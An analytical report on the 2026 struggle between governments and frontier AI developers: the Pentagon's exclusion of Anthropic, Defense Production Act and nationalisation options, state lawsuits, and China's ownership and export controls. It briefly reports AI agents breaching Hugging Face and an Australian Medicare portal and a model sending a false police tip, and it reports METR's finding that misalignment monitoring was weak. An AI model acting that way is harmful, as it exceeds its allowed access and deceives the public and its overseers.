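Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March that the clash was inevitable (quoted in Gruber 2026). He says that international law ultimately rests on power, and that some capabilities limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes that powerful, he argues, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival to the military. Thompson concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves such decisions to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

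Thompson accepts that current models aren't that powerful. He takes Amodei's own forecasts seriously and asks what a state would do if they came true.

The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber disagreed and read it as a case against rule by corporations, since elected leaders rather than chief executives should set defence policy. But Gruber also noted that Congress had played no part in the affair. If the aim is democratic legitimacy, a law restricting or permitting autonomous weapons would have more of it than an ultimatum from one cabinet secretary.

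Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the broad version of the designation "almost surely illegal" and "a psychotic power grab", according to the unsigned *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also joined one of the fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The government had one supporting brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while reserving control over its lawful uses.

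Much of this disagreement is about whether refusing to sell to a military is the same as commanding it. A company that won't supply a weapon has no veto over an army that can buy an equivalent elsewhere. It gets something like a veto only when its product is much better than the alternatives, or when the army has already built it into its systems. Hegseth said that the Department had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic wasn't much of a rival to the military; otherwise, excluding it meant losing something the military couldn't easily replace.

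By December neither of Thompson's outcomes had happened. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic without getting the terms it wanted, Amodei still ran the company, and other agencies still wanted its models. That counts against the idea that the choice is binary, at least with 2026 models and working courts. It doesn't refute Thompson's longer-term prediction, which depends on AI becoming far more powerful. The cryptography findings may be a better test of that prediction, because code-breaking is much closer to a weapon than help with paperwork or intelligence analysis. So far the government has reportedly only made a request.

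### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's unused threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was stronger than exclusion because the Act lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. A court can order compliance, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

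How much this would have achieved depends on what the Pentagon ordered:

- **Claude Gov on the existing terms.** Anthropic would have had to supply it, ahead of other customers if necessary. But it was already willing to do that.
- **Claude Gov without the two exceptions.** This would have taken no engineering, since the exceptions were only contract terms. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic would have argued that the exceptions were among them.
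- **A new Claude, trained to do whatever the military asked.** The regulations also let a company reject orders for things it doesn't supply, so Anthropic would have had an even better defence.

The government could have answered that a supplier shouldn't be able to escape the Act by writing its objections into its terms. It could also have tried a separate, broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which presidents have rarely used since the early Cold War. No court has decided how any of this applies to an AI model.

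Presidents have used the Defense Production Act effectively because the companies involved were already cooperating. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators. The company had never sold them, but it had begun preparing to make them before the order. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make developers of very large models report their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Demanding information is probably easier than demanding work, because officials can check whether a report has arrived more easily than whether engineers have done their best.

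Even a valid order would bind Anthropic and not its researchers, who could resign.

The threat also undermined the designation. As Lin pointed out, invoking the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that Claude endangered it. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a government that truly feared sabotage would hardly want to force the suspect to keep supplying it.

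### Equity stakes

In 2025 the US government became a shareholder in several companies it considers strategic. In June it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries veto rights, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. In July the Pentagon bought into MP Materials, a rare-earth company. In August the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting subsidies that Intel expected to receive anyway.

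None of these companies is a frontier developer, and no federal stake in one is publicly known.

An ordinary stake wouldn't give the government much control over a frontier developer. Its stake in Intel came with no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If it bought 10% of Anthropic, Google or Meta, the founders (and at Anthropic the trust) would still be in control.

A golden share would be more useful. The one in US Steel lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters or closing certain plants, so a version for AI might let him block the sale of a developer or the release of a model. But it would mainly give him the power to forbid things, and wouldn't make researchers train a model they object to.

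The government can't usually take a stake without the company's consent, but it can pressure the company to agree. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign.

A stake would also give the government a financial reason to protect the company. A regulator that owns a tenth of a developer loses money when it delays the developer's best model, and competitors would have reason to distrust its safety decisions.

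### Nationalisation

Under the US Constitution, the government may take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, but the president needs authority from Congress. In 1952, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure. The original Defense Production Act contained powers to requisition property, but Congress let them lapse in 1953.

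With the backing of Congress, the US government has taken very broad control of industry. It ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920. In 1946 it gave itself a monopoly on the materials for nuclear weapons and the plants that make those materials. Thompson's argument implies something similar for AI.

The case for nationalisation rests partly on that precedent. If a model could help destroy a city's power grid, or let a small group dominate everyone else, many people would want it controlled by someone they can vote out. There are practical arguments too. RAND doubts that companies can protect their weights from the most capable states without government help, and a single national project would have no American competitor to race against. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and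 predicted that the government would end up leading the work. He expected the arrangement to look more like the government's relationship with defence contractors than an outright seizure.

In part of the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants that made plutonium, and the chemical company DuPont designed and ran them for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

One objection to nationalising a developer is the price. An October 2025 share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about 150 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research that fiscal year, and compensation would presumably be higher now. Like the buyer of the coal mine in Oliver Hart's example, the government might also get less than it paid for if the researchers left. Foreign customers might trust a model less if the US government owned it.

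A more serious objection is that a government with sole control of the strongest AI would face fewer checks on its behaviour. Hadshar and Davidson argue in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that merging the companies into one project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this. One of Anthropic's two exceptions concerned mass surveillance of Americans, and under nationalisation there would have been no separate company to object. Private ownership is a weak safeguard, since another company can accept what Anthropic refused, but it does make the disagreement public.

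On the evidence of 2026, the case against government ownership is stronger than the case for it. The government has obtained early access, testing and delays from developers without owning them. It failed to obtain willing cooperation, but buying the company wouldn't guarantee that. This could change if models take over most of the research and the staff matter less.

### California's lawsuit

US state governments also have power over these companies. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

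California law generally lets the state's attorney general ask a court for civil penalties and an order to end an unlawful business practice. The order might matter more than the penalties if it required OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or monitor its agents more closely. But the state would first have to win its case, which could take years.

California can also put pressure on developers. Since January 2026 its frontier AI law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, chose not to oppose the company's reorganisation after it accepted conditions on safety and on the foundation's control. OpenAI needed their cooperation, so they could shape its structure without any of the six federal levers.

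The federal government could weaken this power. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override many of those laws. Ordinary lawsuits over harm that has already happened would be harder to block, unless Congress also gave developers immunity.

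## How can developers resist or influence governments?

Developers also have power over governments. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in Foreign Affairs that a handful of technology companies had come to rival states in influence. He called this a "technopolar moment", by analogy with the bipolar world of the Cold War. In a passage that The Week quotes, he wrote that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, where they make most of the rules.

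Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies acted on their own initiative. But in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer also gave a good reason to doubt his own thesis. The servers, money and people behind digital services are all on some state's territory, so governments can restrain the companies if they are willing to.

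By 2025, Bremmer thought the contest between governments and technology companies had become closer to a merger. Governments had returned to export bans and industrial policy, while some technology leaders had gone from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he warned of a "fusion" of the two with fewer checks than before. He pointed to Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over the federal government while still running his companies.

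There is some evidence of fusion in AI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But such relationships can end quickly. Musk and Trump fell out publicly within days of Musk leaving the government, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic less than eight months after signing a contract with it.

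### Agencies that wanted Claude back

In April 2026, two months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation. According to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, one source called the guidance a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials held "table reads" with companies to go through possible wording.

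They had changed their minds because of Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency was already using the model, although its parent department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One source told Axios that others in the department were using it too (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). On 17 April, Amodei met senior officials at the White House, which was seeking wider access to the model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026).

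Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks, didn't have the model. The agency had received only a briefing from Anthropic.

This dependence also weakened the government's case in court. Judge Lin cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Other agencies kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it.

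Still, many agencies were waiting in June. Five people told Washington Technology that the White House cyber office hadn't properly explained how to get or use Mythos (*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). One described a "general prohibition" on further contact with Anthropic, which had itself briefed federal technology chiefs in early May. Another thought access mattered less than the complaints suggested, since an agency would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond.

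The government's June export controls cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). A US official told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick on the night of 12 June after realising that he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If that account is right, the government wanted a general shutdown even though its letter covered only foreigners, and it was prepared to lose a tool that its own agencies were asking for.

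### How long does it take to switch suppliers?

In March, insiders told Axios that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to Claude for military work (*How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*, 2026). They also thought the designation could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars over the coming years. Some of them wanted a deal, so they had a reason to make the split sound damaging to both sides.

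The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic is a better measure of how far developers can resist governments. By late April, OpenAI and Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, though both claim that their agreements respect the two limits Anthropic wanted. On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Eleven days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration.

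The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a South Korean report relaying BBC coverage. The Pentagon had aimed to stop by the end of August but missed that deadline because several of its systems relied on Claude. One was Maven, the Palantir platform that sorts and analyses military intelligence.

The Pentagon therefore took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement to replace Claude. Axios reported that in April the Pentagon was still using Claude on older terms that both sides considered too restrictive, and wasn't getting the latest updates. These were real drawbacks, but the Pentagon could tolerate them. Outsiders can't tell whether the replacements do the work as well as Claude did.

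Anthropic would have had much more leverage if its competitors had also refused, like the OPEC members in Jeffrey Hart's example. But American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree not to sell to a customer, and any developer that sold anyway would win the business.

The government has also made it official policy to have several suppliers. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders the rapid adoption of advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum also requires companies to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that the military depends on, as The Next Web reports in *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of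 conduct" contrary to administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

If the government can enforce these terms, a supplier can no longer threaten to switch off a model that soldiers are using, but it can still refuse to supply the next one.

Anthropic regained some of its standing with the administration by cooperating, but it did not win enough allies there to overrule the Pentagon. In September Lutnick said that the company had "done what we asked" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic had also given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House, after personality clashes under Amodei had made the dispute worse. The day after Lutnick's comment, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk, and three weeks later the appeals court upheld the exclusion (Federal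 Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

### What governments don't know

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Unless officials had noticed the breach themselves, for about three months they could not check for damage or fix the weakness.

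A developer can be late to report an incident without deciding to conceal it, because it first has to notice what its agent did. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). A legal deadline for reporting incidents would help only once the company had found them.

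The US government also relied on a company for its warning about Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told officials several times that it planned to release the model on 9 June, and they didn't object. Officials heard about the bypass two days after the release, when Amazon called them. Amazon is Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier, but Anthropic doesn't control it, so the government didn't depend on Anthropic for the warning. A US official says the government then ran its own tests, which few other governments could have done.

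Independent evaluators can narrow the gap if the developer gives them access. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that people didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

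Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access, and METR published an unflattering result.

A home state can get past some of this secrecy. Congress can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts both hearings and subpoenas. It is harder to know what to ask for and to have people who can understand the answers. NSPM-11 is meant to help with the second problem by creating a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work.

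Governments keep secrets from developers too. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). A developer usually knows far more than the military about how its model behaves but may know very little about how the military uses it.

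### Writing the law

Developers can also try to change the rules. During the Pentagon dispute in February, Froman observed in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that officials and companies were improvising far-reaching decisions without a domestic regulatory framework. Someone has to draft that framework, and developers have the technical knowledge and lawyers to help.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

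If the bill had been the government's only way to block a model at the time of the June shutdown, its court requirement would have forced Commerce to persuade a judge that the Fable 5 bypass could soon lead to catastrophe. Anthropic and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders disagreed that it could, so the government might well have lost. The requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could also keep a dangerous model on sale while officials gathered proof.

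The draft contains a process for blocking unsafe releases, which Anthropic had publicly called for, but the government would have to meet a very high standard to use it. After the leak, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthropic could shape the text more easily while only a few people had read it.

Developers don't all want the same laws. In 2025 parts of the industry backed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it publicly, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill.

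Developers were divided again in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules, began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

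Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's groups may therefore have done poorly mostly because a large swing went against the candidates they backed. The result wasn't a defeat for every developer, since Anthropic had paid for part of the pro-safety campaign.

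Transformer now considers strong AI legislation much more likely. But a bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Companies that have lost influence in Congress can concentrate on persuading the president, as the chip industry has done successfully.

### Could a frontier developer leave?

A company that dislikes its government can threaten to move. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of resistance there to the company's reorganisation. OpenAI denied having plans to leave. Moving to another state would have weakened California's hold on the company but not the federal government's.

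No frontier developer has moved its home out of the United States, so the evidence about whether one could is indirect. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that British officials, hoping to benefit from Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, had drawn up proposals that included a larger London office and a dual stock listing. These would expand the company's presence in Britain without taking it out of American jurisdiction.

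Chips are probably the biggest obstacle to a full move. Froman, like Song and colleagues, says only about 10% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is outside the United States and China. If the same share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, the rest of the world would have had about 2 million. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million at the time, so it would have needed around 60% of them, and many were in data centres run by American companies. This estimate is rough because the 10% comes from a dataset of large clusters, but Anthropic would have needed about 30% even if there were twice as many chips.

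The developer could try to build new data centres abroad, but US export law covers the chips that would go into them. Exports to most allied countries don't need a licence today, but that could change quickly, as the short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025 showed.

The company would also have to move its weights abroad. That looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a foreigner's question does, so the government would have a stronger legal argument than it had in June. It could order the company to apply for a licence before the weights left the country.

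Staff are more mobile, but a government can restrict them too. Under the American chip controls of October 2022, US citizens and residents need a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they live in China. Applying a similar rule to Americans who train models in London would be a large step and certainly end up in court. Foreign researchers would be easier to move, and some might prefer to live elsewhere after the recent immigration restrictions. A handful of them could start a new lab abroad, but without the chips or the old company's weights, it would begin far behind.

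Shareholders would also have reasons to object. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion in July, and two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google, are American. Reincorporating abroad might not lower Anthropic's taxes. Under a 2004 law, the United States usually keeps taxing a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

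Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but this didn't put it beyond the Chinese government's reach. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, the Chinese commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export law. Manus is a useful comparison, although it built its agents on other companies' models and didn't need the chips that a frontier developer does.

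### Washington and everyone else

A developer's most durable power against a determined American government is refusing to do new work, since the government still needs skilled people to make the next model. Inside knowledge also gives a developer power, but for less time, because the government eventually gets some of it through subpoenas and informants. Withdrawing a model that is already in use gives a developer less leverage once the government has found another supplier, and the threat to leave the country is barely credible. A developer's influence over legislation depends on who holds office, and a competitor may have spent money to get the opposite result.

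Smaller states are in a much weaker position because they can't easily switch to a domestic supplier and have few staff who could test a frontier model. Bremmer's best example is Ukraine, which relied on Musk's Starlink satellites to stay online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, he refused, and Ukraine had no comparable network. A ministry that builds its services on one American model could become just as dependent.

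Withdrawing a service can also change a foreign law. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia in protest at a bill that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. A threat to withdraw is less convincing when the company depends on the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days said it had no plans to leave.

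Froman thinks middle-sized countries can create a lot of friction for American companies by each adopting different rules. But Washington sometimes takes the companies' side. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Foreign governments have most reason to fear this version of Bremmer's fusion, because the United States may negotiate for a company that could never defeat them on its own.

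## Is control divided differently in China?

Private companies build most of China's frontier models, as they do in the United States. The Chinese government has more ways to intervene in these companies than the US government does, and a company has much less chance of defeating it in court. But Chinese officials, like American ones, depend on the companies' engineers, and several recent government decisions have left developers considerable freedom to release models and make money abroad.

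### Who owns the developers

| Developer | Models | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Global investors (about 60%), founders and staff, according to the company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who controlled about 84% in early 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Founders and investors, including Alibaba, which disclosed a stake of about 36% in 2024 |
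| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Founders, technology companies, city government funds and, since January 2026, shareholders in Hong Kong |
| Huawei | Pangu | Its employees, according to the company |

Some of these stakes have probably shrunk as the companies raised more money.

Huawei is the hardest case. Its employees hold "virtual shares" that pay them part of the profits, but a trade union committee is the registered owner of about 99% of the company. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies and ultimately to the Communist Party. They concluded that if Huawei's committee works like an ordinary union, the state may effectively own the company. Huawei replies that the union has only an administrative role and that representatives elected by employees run the company.

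State funds matter more at Zhipu. Hangzhou city funds invested over 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in March 2025, and Zhuhai and Chengdu soon followed. In January 2025 the central government had set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. In February Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, more than six times as much, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state has a bigger share of the chip industry, where its companies and funds are the largest shareholders in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips.

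The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers all mainland buyers, not only the government. Many of the biggest are private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The state owns some of the chips, since it controls the three large telecoms carriers, which run AI data centres, and local governments have paid for many others. But much of that capacity has contributed little to frontier AI. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle.

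### How the government intervenes

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rule dates from August 2023 and applies to services that could influence public opinion, which covers nearly every chatbot. An official technical document from February 2024 describes the tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when regulators cleared a first group of companies. A developer can still train a model and use it internally without registering it.

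Regulators can also get companies to change products that are already on sale. In April 2026 the CAC issued rules for services that imitate human personalities and maintain emotional relationships with users. ByteDance and Alibaba had switched off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen by the time the rules took effect on 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over lost chat histories. The rules excluded workplace assistants and customer service bots, but Alibaba also stopped Qwen's broader agent functions, so the companies may have gone further than they had to.

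A tiny shareholding can give the state a seat on a company's board. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund set up by the CAC, took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. One director can't outvote the other two, but he learns the company's plans early, and they know he represents the bodies that regulate the company. Both subsidiaries publish content, so it isn't clear that the state uses such shares to influence how developers train models.

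The Communist Party also has its own organisations inside private companies. Party rules require one wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires the company to support its activities. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In that case the regulators forced the closure, and a stronger party committee was part of the company's response. Committees in private companies don't usually have a formal vote on business decisions, and outsiders rarely learn what they do.

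Officials can also stop people from travelling. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Researchers who can't travel can't easily take their know-how to a foreign developer, even if they resign.

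Officials also influence which chips companies buy. This began well before they held back the H200s that Washington had approved. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

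Choosing a developer's chips doesn't guarantee that the state will get a model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The Pentagon would have faced the same difficulty if it had tried to force Anthropic to train a new Claude, except that DeepSeek seems to have been willing to try.

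A dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic would also look different in China because many of the best Chinese models have open weights. An army can download DeepSeek's models and use them even if the company objects.

### The sale of Manus

Singh and Reuel write that one way an AI company can undermine a state's power is to move to a country with weaker rules. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the Manus agent, tried to move out of China. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

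Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the price was $2–2.5 billion and several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it.

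Meta had said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but by mid-June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee (*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete the data some users had created since the purchase. The founders are back in charge, but the company's future ownership isn't settled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent the largest shareholder.

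Chinese officials had no authority over Singapore's company register, but they could put pressure on the founders. They also had some influence over Meta. Although Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, Chinese companies advertising to foreigners there brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, several times what it paid for Manus. Meta has never said that this was why it complied.

Rong reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised Manus for developing its technology in China and then selling it through a shell company in Singapore. Rong thinks the case pushed the government to write general rules. The State Council's new regulations on outbound investment came on 1 July, and a proposal on technology exports followed in October.

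### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

A banned technology can't leave the country at all. The ban would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also cover the core technology behind models trained on the most sensitive national data and behind agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

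A restricted technology needs a licence. Rong explains that the core technology of a large model falls into this group if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The Biden administration used the first threshold for closed models in January 2025. The last is unusual because a model can stop meeting it when competitors release better ones.

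Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Yet the new controls would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, because they exempt technology that is already public and Baidu hasn't published that model's weights.

How a company takes a restricted model abroad makes a large difference, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson set out in answers to reporters:

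| What the company does | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | No licence |
| Publishes the model's technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on somebody else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The American directive of June did nearly the opposite by treating a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export. The Chinese draft also gives a developer that wants foreign customers a reason to publish its weights. But even an automatic licence requires the company to tell the government about a release, and the government could later make the licence harder to get.

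The first duty, registration, took effect on the day of the announcement, before the list was final. Companies must register any export of a listed technology, whether planned or already under way. This covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and coming under foreign control, so a company in Manus's position would have to report its sale beforehand. On the form, companies must give the parties, destination, purpose and cost.

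Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for years, so the announcement was mainly reassurance. The same account said that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also became available for download that week (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

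The public comment period closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had not published a final list, so the registration duty was still in force.

### Is the Party in command?

Segal has little doubt that control is divided differently in China. He says the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards the government's goals, although he accepts that the companies' interests don't always overlap with the government's.

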